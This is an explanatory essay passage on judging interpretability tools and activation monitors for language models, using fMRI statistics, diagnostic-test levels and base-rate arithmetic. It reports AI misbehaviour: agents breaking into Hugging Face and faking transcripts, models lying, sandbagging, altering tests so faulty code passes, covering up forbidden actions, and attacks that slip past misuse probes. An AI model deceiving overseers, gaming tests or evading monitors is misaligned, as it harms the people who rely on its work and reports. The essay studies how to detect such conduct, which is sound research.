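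Testing voxels one at a time did not produce too many false positives and was, if anything, too strict. A more popular method did produce too many. It keeps every voxel above an initial threshold, then checks whether any cluster of the remaining voxels is larger than noise would produce. With a lenient initial threshold of *p* = 0.01, the false-positive rate was 50% or more, according to Nichols's post *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016) on the NISOx blog. At *p* = 0.001, the rate was much closer to 5%, but almost always above it.

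The software assumed that the similarity between voxels falls off with distance along a bell curve, and in the same way across the whole brain. In real scans it falls off more slowly and varies from place to place, so noise forms larger clusters than the formula allows for. A method that avoids these assumptions by reshuffling the data many times to see how large clusters become by chance gave about the right false-positive rate in most cases.

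The original article mentioned 40,000 fMRI studies, and the press treated all of them as in doubt. Nichols regretted the figure and estimated that about 3,500 papers had used the cluster method with the lenient threshold and another 13,000 had made no correction at all. Even the 3,500 were not necessarily wrong, because a strong effect would probably survive a better analysis. *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* replies that the method fails only with a lenient threshold, and that this was already well known. If so, many users were still unaware of it, since 142 of the 270 studies in the updated survey that used the cluster method had a threshold more lenient than 0.001 or did not report one.

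Other critics doubted that scans of resting people were a fair test. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (*Cluster failure revisited*, 2018) repeated the work with two pretend tasks and different timing for each person, and the error rates did not fall. But they also found that one of their three collections of scans was so noisy, apparently because of the body's own rhythms, that even the reshuffling method gave too many false positives until they cleaned the data. Data that contain nothing to detect are hard to find. Networks with random weights have a similar drawback, because they still preserve much of the information about the words they receive.

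Few interpretability tools come with a stated false-positive rate. The fMRI case suggests that researchers should measure this rate rather than derive it from theory, which is much easier to do with networks than with people.

### Seventy analyses of the same data

In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same fMRI data from 108 people who had made decisions about risky gains and losses. All but one team had published fMRI research before. The teams had up to 100 days to answer yes or no to nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions. Each team analyzed the data the way it normally would, and no two teams chose the same analysis.

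For one hypothesis, 84.3% of the teams answered yes, and for three others only 5.7% did. For the remaining five, between 21.4% and 37.1% answered yes, so a reader's conclusion would have depended on which team's paper they read. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, where the maximum possible is 50%.

In a prediction market, researchers who had analysed the data themselves expected about 60% of the answers to be yes, and other researchers expected 69%, but the actual average was under a third.

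The teams' maps agreed more than their yes-or-no answers did. Before a team applies a cut-off, its map has a number for every voxel. For each hypothesis, a large group of teams had strongly correlated maps at this stage. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues combined the maps, they found support for four of the hypotheses, including three for which most teams had answered no. *Go Figure* criticizes people for nearly always citing the study for the disagreement and overlooking this agreement. Some of the disagreement came from errors. For two hypotheses, seven teams had maps that pointed the opposite way from the others, and at least four of these teams had failed to separate the effect of a gain from the brain activity involved in doing the task generally.

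Interpretability results depend on cut-offs too. Lindsey and colleagues removed the parts with little effect from their Dallas diagram, and researchers include a connection in a circuit only if its score is high enough. Two teams could measure similar influences and still publish different circuits. If they also published the full scores, others could see whether they disagreed about the network or only about the cut-off.

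### "The deception feature was active"

Even when a region really is active, researchers must still work out what the activity means. An ordinary experiment puts people in a known mental state and records which regions become active. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, Poldrack (2006) calls the opposite step, from an active region to a mental state, reverse inference. In one of Poldrack's examples, a region associated with reward was more active in rats suckling their pups than in rats given cocaine, and the researchers concluded that suckling was more rewarding. Poldrack's *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data* quotes a press claim, based on increased activity in a region called the insula, that some American voters felt disgust at pictures of the politician John Edwards.

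*Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* points out that this reasoning works only if the activity is specific to one mental state. Many regions are active in several, so an active region is at best a clue. How good a clue depends on two probabilities:

Bayes factor = P(region active, given the process) / P(region active, without the process)

odds afterwards = Bayes factor × odds beforehand

Poldrack calculated this for part of Broca's area, a region long associated with language, from a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons.

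| | Language tasks | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The region was active in 19% of the language comparisons and 8.5% of the others, which gives a Bayes factor of 2.3. If someone thought there was a 50% chance that a task involved language, seeing the region active should raise their estimate to 69%. By a common convention, a factor below 3 is weak evidence. Smaller regions gave stronger evidence, with a factor of 4.5 for a cube 4 mm wide and 1.7 for one 40 mm wide.

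Now suppose that an audit of a language model contains the sentence "the deception feature was active". The reasoning behind it might be:

1. A feature is strongly active on texts about lying, so researchers label it "deception".
2. The feature was active while the model answered a user.
3. Therefore the model was deceiving the user.

The conclusion is about something the model did, and it does not follow from a label based on texts the model processed. The user may have asked about a con artist in a novel, or the model may have been representing the user as dishonest. It may also have been representing a false answer that it did not give.

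To measure the strength of the evidence, researchers would need to know how often the feature is active when the model is deceiving someone and how often it is active when the model is not. They can estimate the second rate by running the model on many ordinary conversations. To estimate the first, they need conversations in which the model is known to have deceived someone, and they lack that reference standard for natural deception. Poldrack could sort the brain studies because the experimenters knew what tasks they had set.

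Researchers can also intervene on a network, which Poldrack could not do with published scans. If the model gives an answer they know is false, they can suppress the feature and see whether the answer becomes true. If it does, and suppressing other features has no such effect, the case for deception is much stronger, although the intervention might have worked through a pathway the model does not normally use.

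### Six levels of evidence for a scan

A scan can be sharp and accurate but still do patients no good. Fryback and Thornbury (1991), in *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging*, therefore sorted the evidence for a scan into six levels. Success at a lower level is necessary for success at the higher ones but does not guarantee it. *Clinical utility of genomic sequencing* applies the same scale to DNA tests. The last column below extends it to interpretability, which is a judgement and not part of the original scale.

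| Level | Question about a scan | Comparable evidence for an interpretability tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical quality | Is the image clear and reliable? | An autoencoder's reconstruction error, or a circuit's faithfulness score |
| 2. Diagnostic accuracy | Does it distinguish patients who have the disease from those who don't? | A probe's accuracy on labelled examples, or success at finding a known circuit |
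| 3. Diagnostic thinking | Does it change the doctor's opinion? | Whether auditors reach the right conclusion more often with the tool than without it |
| 4. Treatment | Does it change what the doctor does? | Whether developers retrain a model or delay its release because of a finding |
| 5. Patient outcome | Are patients better off? | Whether the resulting model does less harm |
| 6. Social value | Are the benefits worth the cost to society? | Whether the same money would have prevented more harm if spent on other tests |

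Most of the results on faithfulness, reconstruction and known circuits belong to the first two levels. Google DeepMind's sparse autoencoders kept improving at level 1 without becoming more useful for practical tasks. In *AuditBench*, a tool sometimes succeeded at level 2 but failed at level 3 because the auditing agent did not follow up on the features it had found. Natural language autoencoders have reached level 3, since agents found a planted motive more often with them than without. The result that comes closest to level 4 is their use in helping to explain Claude's Russian replies, because someone could then correct the faulty training data. None of these studies measured whether users were better off.

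Radiologists have much the same problem. *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology* reports that radiology research rarely gets beyond technical quality and accuracy. A more accurate diagnosis often does not help the patient, though researchers tend to assume it will. *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, which reviews 100 commercial AI products, divides the first level into whether the software works consistently and whether its output could be clinically useful, for instance because it agrees with an established method. The same division would help with evaluating circuits, because a circuit diagram can be reproducible and still contain nothing that an auditor needs to know.

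According to *Radiology in the era of value-based healthcare*, a joint statement by several radiology societies, experts generally think a scan adds value for patients only from level 4 upward. The statement contrasts an excellent MRI of a healthy 42-year-old who has had back pain for two weeks with an average CT scan of a young painter who has fallen off a ladder. The CT scan may do more good, even though its image quality is lower. By the same reasoning, a crude probe for a dangerous behaviour could be worth more than a very detailed account of how a model recalls state capitals.

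### How far the comparison goes

The comparison with medicine supports one of Amodei's hopes, that a test can be good enough before anyone has a full explanation. Radiologists find brain tumours without knowing how the brain thinks, and a monitor might reliably catch some kind of misbehaviour even if nobody could trace the circuit behind it. But radiologists learned what tumours look like from many cases that pathologists had confirmed, and nobody has a similar collection of confirmed cases for deceptive models.

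Medicine has no real counterpart to a single checkup that finds most kinds of problem. Doctors usually order a scan to answer a specific question about a patient, and they combine it with an examination and other tests. Even Jeong's framework includes four more layers of assessment, covering matters such as a model's behaviour and its instructions, and three of these exist only as ideas. Searching for every fault at once, among millions of features, would also risk the kind of false positives that Bennett and colleagues demonstrated with the salmon.

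The comparison is most misleading about treatment. A drug can shrink a tumour, but it does not select for tumours that look like healthy tissue, whereas retraining could select for a faulty model that looks sound. If developers retrain a model until its scan is clean, the fault may be gone, or it may have taken a form that the scan misses. They could not find out which by repeating the same scan. They would need a different test that they had not used to guide the training.

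## Error rates and base rates

A monitor that reads a model's activations to detect a problem is a diagnostic test. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. Specificity is one minus the false-positive rate. Interpreting a particular result requires the predictive value, which is the probability that the result is right. This depends on sensitivity, specificity and the base rate, which is how common the problem is among the things tested.

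### What a flag is worth

Suppose a company runs a monitor over 100,000 transcripts, and the model misbehaved in 100 of them. The monitor has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | Bad transcripts | Harmless transcripts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 flags are right, or about 9%. Harmless transcripts outnumber bad ones by 999 to 1, so a mistake on 1% of them produces ten times as many flags as all the real cases. Bayes' rule gives the same answer without the table:

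P(bad, given a flag) = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Poldrack used Bayes factors to measure the strength of evidence from brain scans, and the factor for Broca's area was 2.3. A flag from this monitor has a Bayes factor of 95, which is much stronger evidence, but the starting odds are so low that the flag is still probably wrong.

When a problem is this rare, avoiding false alarms helps much more than catching the last few cases. Perfect sensitivity would raise the share of flags that are correct only from 8.7% to 9.1%, but lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

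A flag that is right 9% of the time can still be useful, because it lets reviewers find 95 of the 100 bad transcripts by reading 1,094 instead of 100,000. But a company that closed a customer's account after every flag would be wrong about 91% of the time.

### What a clean result is worth

An audit usually concerns one model, so there is no count of cases to supply the base rate. The auditors have to start from a judgement. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that the model has a hidden aim, and their test, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, finds nothing. The chance that the model has a hidden aim anyway is

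(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.02 / 0.78 ≈ 2.6%

This is reassuring if the sensitivity really is 90%. Researchers normally measure sensitivity on faults they planted, and Szablewski and colleagues found that the way they plant a fault can change the detection rate several times over. If the test catches only 30% of hidden aims that arise naturally, the calculation becomes

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.14 / 0.90 ≈ 16%

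The auditors have then learned very little, since they began at 20%. They would see exactly the same clean result in both cases.

The conclusion from a positive result depends less on the test's sensitivity than the conclusion from a negative one. A positive result would raise the probability of a hidden aim from 20% to 82% if sensitivity were 90%, and to 60% if it were only 30%. An auditor who has overestimated the test's sensitivity is therefore misled more by a negative result than by a positive one.

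### Screening everything and following up a suspicion

Suppose the company uses the same monitor only on transcripts that users have complained about, and one in five of these is bad. A flag is now right 96% of the time, because selecting by complaint has already removed most of the harmless transcripts.

Screening also gives a monitor many chances to raise a false alarm about the same piece of work, just as testing thousands of voxels produced false positives in the dead salmon. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, applies the same arithmetic to AI agents, which may take many steps to finish one task. If the errors are independent, a false-positive rate of 5% per check gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten checks and a 64% chance over twenty. A developer who reports a rate of 1% should therefore say whether it is per message, per conversation or per task.

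Large volumes are usually screened by running a quick test on everything and a more demanding test on whatever the quick one flags. Suppose the company runs a second test, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, on its 1,094 flagged transcripts. The second test flags about 86 of the 95 bad transcripts and about 10 of the 999 harmless ones, so roughly 90% of its flags are right. It has to examine only about 1% of all the transcripts.

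This arrangement misses any bad transcript that either test misses, so it catches 86 instead of 95. The calculation also assumes that the tests make unrelated mistakes. If both flag the same odd but harmless transcripts, the second test will remove far fewer false alarms.

### Monitors for real traffic

Two developers have published error rates for probes they built for commercial models. Both systems monitor for misuse by users, which is easier to define than deception by the model.

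*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for detecting attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a separate language model. The system then combines the two scores. The researchers ran it on real traffic in December 2025. The probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. The probe can be oversensitive because the exchanges it passes on get a second check before anyone is refused.

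The 0.05% is the share of all traffic that was flagged, not a measured false-positive rate, because nobody had labelled the exchanges. But nearly all of them were presumably harmless, so the false-positive rate can hardly be much higher than 0.05%. Even with a rate that low, most flags could be wrong. If one exchange in 100,000 were a real attempt to build a weapon, a million exchanges would contain ten attempts and produce 500 flags, so at most 2% of the flags would be right.

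Nobody knows the system's sensitivity on real traffic either, since measuring it would require finding the attempts it missed. Instead, Cunningham and colleagues had people try to defeat it. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, the testers found one serious weakness, and no single method got detailed answers to all eight target questions. On attempted attacks, the probe's scores agreed less with those of a separate classifier than the scores of two separate classifiers agreed with each other. This is some evidence that the two stages make different mistakes, which they need to do to work well together.

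*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini, but the error rates below come from test sets. The researchers compared their chosen probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that read and judged each prompt.

| Prompts | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
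|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | False alarm | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless questions about security | False alarm | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless conversations about security | False alarm | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short requests for an attack | Miss | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests inside very long prompts | Miss | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that gradually turn malicious | Miss | 26.3% | 13.5% |
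| Attacks disguised by known tricks | Miss | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks that a model rewrote as stories | Miss | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe's sensitivity ranges from about 58% to 98%, depending on the kind of attack, so no single figure describes it. An older design, which averages its score over the whole prompt, missed 14% of the short attack requests but 99% of those inside very long prompts, where a few harmful words have little effect on the average. Testing that design only on short requests would greatly overstate its sensitivity.

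Because attacks are rare, Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when they set the threshold. They also tried using the probe to classify the clear cases and sending only the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When about 8% of prompts went to Gemini, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either did alone, although the margins of error were wide.

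### High scores and useless alarms

Most research on probes reports the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead of these two error rates. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The measure is convenient because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but a working monitor needs one.

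Suppose a probe scores 1,000 harmless transcripts and some bad ones. Twenty of the harmless transcripts score higher than every bad one, and the other 980 score lower than every bad one. The AUROC is 0.98, which looks excellent. But if a company using the probe can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of harmless transcripts, it has to set the threshold among those top twenty scores, and the probe catches none of the bad transcripts.

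Gao found a similar case with a probe meant to predict whether an AI agent based on Qwen2.5-7B would obey instructions planted in the output of its software tools. The probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once in ten attempts. Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases and so treats the result as inconclusive. In two other settings, monitors with AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 caught 64% and 72% of cases at the same 5% limit, which is useful but much lower than readers might expect from the AUROCs.

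Other probes look worse once their false alarms are reported. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model has called a software tool incorrectly. When set to catch 90% of the errors, they also flagged about 34% of correct calls by models with 70 billion weights, and 50% to 60% by models with about 8 billion.

To be 95% confident that a threshold's false-positive rate is at most 5%, a developer needs to test at least 59 independent harmless examples and see no false alarms. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of that result would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. The same reasoning gives about 300 examples for a limit of 1% and 3,000 for 0.1%. The developer may also need to reset the threshold after updating the model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that routine updates can change the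 false-positive rate at a fixed threshold while the AUROC hardly moves. Checking only the AUROC would miss most of these failures, but rerunning the monitor on a trusted set of harmless prompts reveals most of them.

### Probes for deception

In February 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published a deception probe that much later work has used as a baseline. They told a model to pretend to be either honest or dishonest, supplied factual statements as its replies, and trained the probe to identify the instruction from the model's activations. They left out the last few tokens of each statement so that the probe could not simply rely on whether the statement was true.

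They then tested the probe on more realistic deception. In one test, the model played a stock trader who acts on an illegal tip and then has to answer a manager's question about it. Others involved characters with a reason to lie, or a model that deliberately underperformed on a safety test. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on data sets such as insider trading and deliberate underperformance, but it sometimes flagged completely honest answers. Later researchers found that probes of this type also flag fiction and harmless role-play.

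The original article reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a false-positive rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe classifies each answer by its average token score. Correcting the threshold reduced the share of deceptive answers caught on the role-playing data from 96% to 73.2%.

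The probe also transfers poorly. Natarajan and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten data sets, where its average AUROC was 0.689. It scored 0.518 on deliberate underperformance, which is close to guessing. It scored 0.374 on a data set in which the model is under pressure to deny a fact it knows, so the probe tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The best wording of the honest and dishonest instructions depended on the kind of deception, and choosing the best wording for each data set in hindsight raised the average to 0.797. Probes trained on part of a data set and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Something in the activations therefore separates honest from deceptive answers within each data set, but it may differ between data sets.

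Probes meant to detect deception may instead detect whether a model is following instructions. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* by asking a model questions such as "What is 7+6?" and telling it to answer in square brackets. The true answer came in the wrong brackets, "(13)", and the false one in the right brackets, "[11]". The probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained on honest and dishonest instructions had an AUROC of 0.17 on this test, so it usually rated the false answer as more honest. Seven of the other eight versions of earlier probes also scored below 0.5, and the one exception did badly on other tests.

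The researchers then trained a new probe partly on examples in which the model had been told to answer wrongly, so that following instructions no longer coincided with telling the truth. It scored 1.0 on the brackets test and 0.976 when the model was told to play someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. This is an improvement, but they designed the training data with these confusions in mind and expect others to remain.

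All of these tests rely heavily on models told to lie or play a part. Cooney and colleagues also trained 13 models to keep secrets. One of them reasons privately that the user is a woman, uses feminine forms when translating her words into French, and then denies knowing her gender. Detection was much worse on these models than on the same base models prompted to lie. Balanced accuracy here is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing gives 0.5.

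| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's method | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| A probe that reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

A language model that read the secretive models' written reasoning did better, at 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only the cases in which that reasoning showed the hidden belief. The first probe's AUROC on these models was still 0.75, so its scores contained some information that was lost when the threshold was applied.

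Even the better figures would be too low for screening. The best probe on GLM 5.1, a large open model, had a balanced accuracy of 0.91. If it were right 91% of the time on both lies and honest answers, it would catch 91 of the bad transcripts among the 100,000 and flag 8,991 harmless ones. Only about 1% of its flags would be right. Accuracy may fall further when a model is trained against the detector.

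### What counts as deception?

To measure any of these error rates, researchers need examples they agree are deceptive and others they agree are honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that such examples do not yet exist for strategic deception, the kind that matters most. They define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something.

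Misleading behaviour may be only a habit. An opossum that plays dead fools predators without any view about what they believe. Smith and colleagues describe a model that learned to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which decided who got the loan. Training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities but penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries, and the model began to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It might have been planning to get around the penalty, or it might have acquired a habit of harsh wording. One test is to change what the model has reason to believe about its reader and see whether its approach changes, but few data sets include this test.

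Role-play makes it harder to label answers as honest or dishonest. In one widely used benchmark, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely answered that everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. The benchmark would count this answer as dishonest, although the model may not have been trying to deceive anyone.

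A prompt can also change what a model believes, or at least what it consistently says. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. If Gemini had accepted the claim, "I am Qwen" was a mistake rather than a lie.

Researchers classify these cases differently, and their choices change the error rates. Von Klinski and colleagues count the claims of a model playing a flat-earther as lies if it gives the correct answer in its normal role, because readers see the same falsehood whatever the reason for it. A company that wants to catch scheming and has many customers who write fiction would count a flag on those claims as a false alarm. The same probe scores could therefore give a high sensitivity under one definition and a high false-positive rate under the other.

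A narrower definition of lying makes agreement easier. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. Anyone can apply this rule, but it covers only lies told on request, not those a model with a hidden aim would tell for its own reasons.

Even a clear rule can produce bad labels. Cooney and colleagues used a language model to check the labels in a data set of exam questions on dangerous subjects, where a wrong answer given under pressure counted as a lie. The model's judgments differed from the labels for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the supposedly honest answers. If the model's judgments were all correct, a perfect detector scored against the original labels would appear to have a sensitivity of 66% and a false-positive rate of 13%.

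Bad labels can also make a detector look better than it is. To show that a model is lying, researchers must show that it believes something else, which is itself a form of lie detection. Current models often reveal what they believe in their written reasoning, and Smith and colleagues accept this as good evidence for now. But a set of lies identified this way leaves out any that the model's reasoning did not reveal, and a detector's sensitivity to those could be much lower. In the audit example, that would be the difference between 2.6% and 16%.

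Smith and colleagues suggest that it may be more practical to build detectors for specific things current models do, such as altering a program's tests so that faulty code passes. People can check whether a model changed the tests without determining what it believed. Researchers could then measure both error rates properly for cheating on tests, but not for strategic deception.

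## Finding a problem and ruling one out

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Investigators from METR, an independent evaluator, read the agents' transcripts and found that the agents had successfully faked parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated. Henry notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026) that the investigators could not rule out having missed better fakes.

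One faked passage is enough to show that an agent tampered with a transcript. To show that a transcript is genuine, investigators would have to exclude every way of faking it, including ways they have never seen. Auditors of a model face the same asymmetry:

- A model has a problem if it behaves badly on at least one input.
- A model is free of the problem if it behaves well on every input.

One example can prove that a network has a problem, but examples without the problem can't rule it out unless they cover every input. Checking every input is infeasible for a language model, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens.

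Studying the internals could help, because one mechanism covers many inputs. If auditors know that a model finds a city's state and then that state's capital, they do not need to test every city. But to rule out a bad behaviour this way, they would have to show that no other mechanism in the network produces it.

Confirming a problem is also easier than ruling one out. When a natural language autoencoder's output suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was mistaking English speakers for Russians, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for faulty training examples and found them. If the output had suggested no problem, they would not have known what to look for.

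Developers sometimes train a model to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge and then test it with questions. A low score suggests that the knowledge is gone. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined the neurons of public models trained to unlearn cybersecurity facts, and concluded that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Finding the facts was good evidence that the unlearning had failed, but not finding them would have been much weaker evidence that it had worked.

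### The argument for complete understanding

Some researchers conclude from this asymmetry that only a complete explanation of a network can show that it is safe. The argument has three premises:

1. A model's most dangerous behaviour may be so rare that nobody sees it in testing.
2. A partial explanation leaves some of the network unexplained, and the mechanism behind that behaviour may be there.
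3. Only a complete explanation can show that the unexplained part is harmless.

Rare behaviour is hard to rule out by testing. To be 95% confident that a model does something catastrophic in no more than one conversation in a million, testers would need about three million conversations without a catastrophe. The model could still cause about a thousand catastrophes over a billion conversations with users. The test conversations would also have to resemble real ones, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

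But the serious problems developers have found so far were not this rare. Lindsey mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people and computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on a benchmark, and nobody had to search millions of conversations to find the attack. Dangers that are both rare and catastrophic may also exist, but nobody knows how many.

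The premise about the unexplained part is also plausible. Circuits usually leave a good deal of a model's behaviour unexplained, and the 30 million features that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet would be 3% of a billion. If a dangerous feature were equally likely to be any of the billion, a search of the known ones would have a 3% chance of including it. The real chance might be lower, because autoencoders tend to miss rare features.

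However, some dangerous behaviour would be harder to hide than this suggests. To deceive auditors throughout a long task, a model has to plan and keep track of what the auditors know. It probably uses the same mechanisms for other tasks, so researchers might already understand some of them. A memorised response to one trigger phrase needs far fewer mechanisms. The premise therefore seems more worrying for simple triggers than for elaborate schemes, though this is a conjecture.

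The claim that only a complete explanation is adequate is the weakest of the three, because researchers can sometimes put a limit on how much a part of the network affects the output without understanding that part. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever its score for refusing is higher than its score for complying. If the explained part of the network always puts refusing ahead by at least 2 points, and the unexplained part can never change the gap by more than 0.5, the model will refuse whatever the unexplained part does. But the limit must hold on every input, and researchers normally measure only averages. Whether anyone can establish such limits for a large network is a practical question, and the results so far are discouraging.

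### Listing every feature

A complete account might be a list of everything a network represents, which auditors could search for dangerous entries. They would also need to know how the model uses each feature, because a feature labelled "deception" can be active for harmless reasons.

The danger may also come from a combination of harmless-looking parts. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, points out that a single neuron cannot be deceptive, so an auditor who checked neurons one at a time would pass every model. Deception would depend on how the parts interact. A billion features form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, and the problem might involve more than two features.

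Researchers also don't know when a list of features is complete, because they choose the size of an autoencoder's dictionary. This difficulty would largely disappear if people could understand the neurons themselves, because a network has a fixed number of them. Cammarata (2026), who works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people often can. Cammarata thinks researchers misread their early evidence for superposition. One famous neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata now believes the neuron was responding to a V shape they share.

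Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of neurons have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. The estimate counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and the figures depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

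The two estimates can differ this much because they measure different things. Cammarata counts neurons that a person can describe, but someone could describe every neuron without knowing how they produce an answer together. The count also leaves out attention, because neurons are part of the MLP steps. Even on Cammarata's figures, tens of thousands of Qwen's roughly 1.6 million neurons would remain unexplained, easily enough to contain a trigger.

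A neuron may also look simple only on the inputs researchers happened to study, as BERT's neuron 221 did. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises Goodfire's work but recalls that interpretability was supposed to help people anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Goodfire found that discarding the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a model raised its average prediction error by only 2.9%. This suggests that a short explanation could cover most ordinary text, but a rare behaviour might depend on the discarded activations.

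### Proofs from an explanation

An explanation can also be the basis for a mathematical guarantee. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on very small transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. They trained 151 models from different random starting points, with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

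They first worked out how the models did it. The head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to any number as to the number one below it, and then copies what it attends to into the output. It therefore puts about 53% of its attention on the 50 when given 50, 49, 49 and 49, and about 80% when given 50, 48, 48 and 48.

They then used this explanation to prove statements of the form

average accuracy over all inputs ≥ *b*

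The simplest proof is to run the model on all 64⁴ (16,777,216) possible inputs, without using the explanation. This gives the exact accuracy but would be infeasible for a language model.

The "cubic" proof separates attending from copying. Because of the way attention averages what it reads, the model must be right on an input if it is right on certain simpler inputs. Each simpler input keeps the original's largest number and last number, and contains at most one other value. The number of simpler inputs grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. Even shorter proofs use the rest of the explanation, for instance by grouping all sufficiently small numbers and assuming the worst case for that group.

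The proof assumes that whatever the explanation leaves out harms the model's performance as much as possible. This is in effect a severe ablation that sets the unexplained activations to their most harmful values.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average of 151 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Shorter than cubic | about 2 million | 70.2% |
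| The same, with attention and another component simplified | about 2 million | 61.0% |
| Shorter than cubic, without one refinement | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The refinement relies on the fact that some quantities barely change from one input to another. The proof calculates each quantity's average and assumes the worst case only for the small deviations from it. This doubled the guarantee with roughly the same amount of computation.

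Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. But among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was stronger for models that matched the explanation more closely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore recommend such proofs for judging explanations in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025). This avoids some of the problems with faithfulness scores, which can be high even when the explanation is wrong. A wrong explanation can weaken a proof's guarantee but can't make it false.

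Even a strong guarantee of this kind would not rule out a rare failure. The cubic proof leaves 4.7% of inputs, about 790,000, unaccounted for, although the average model is wrong on only about 13,000. If one of the unaccounted-for inputs caused a disaster, the proof would not reveal it. The same method could in principle prove a statement about disasters instead of average accuracy, but someone would first have to define the disaster mathematically. Failure is easy to define when the task is finding the largest of four numbers, but nobody knows how to define deception this way.

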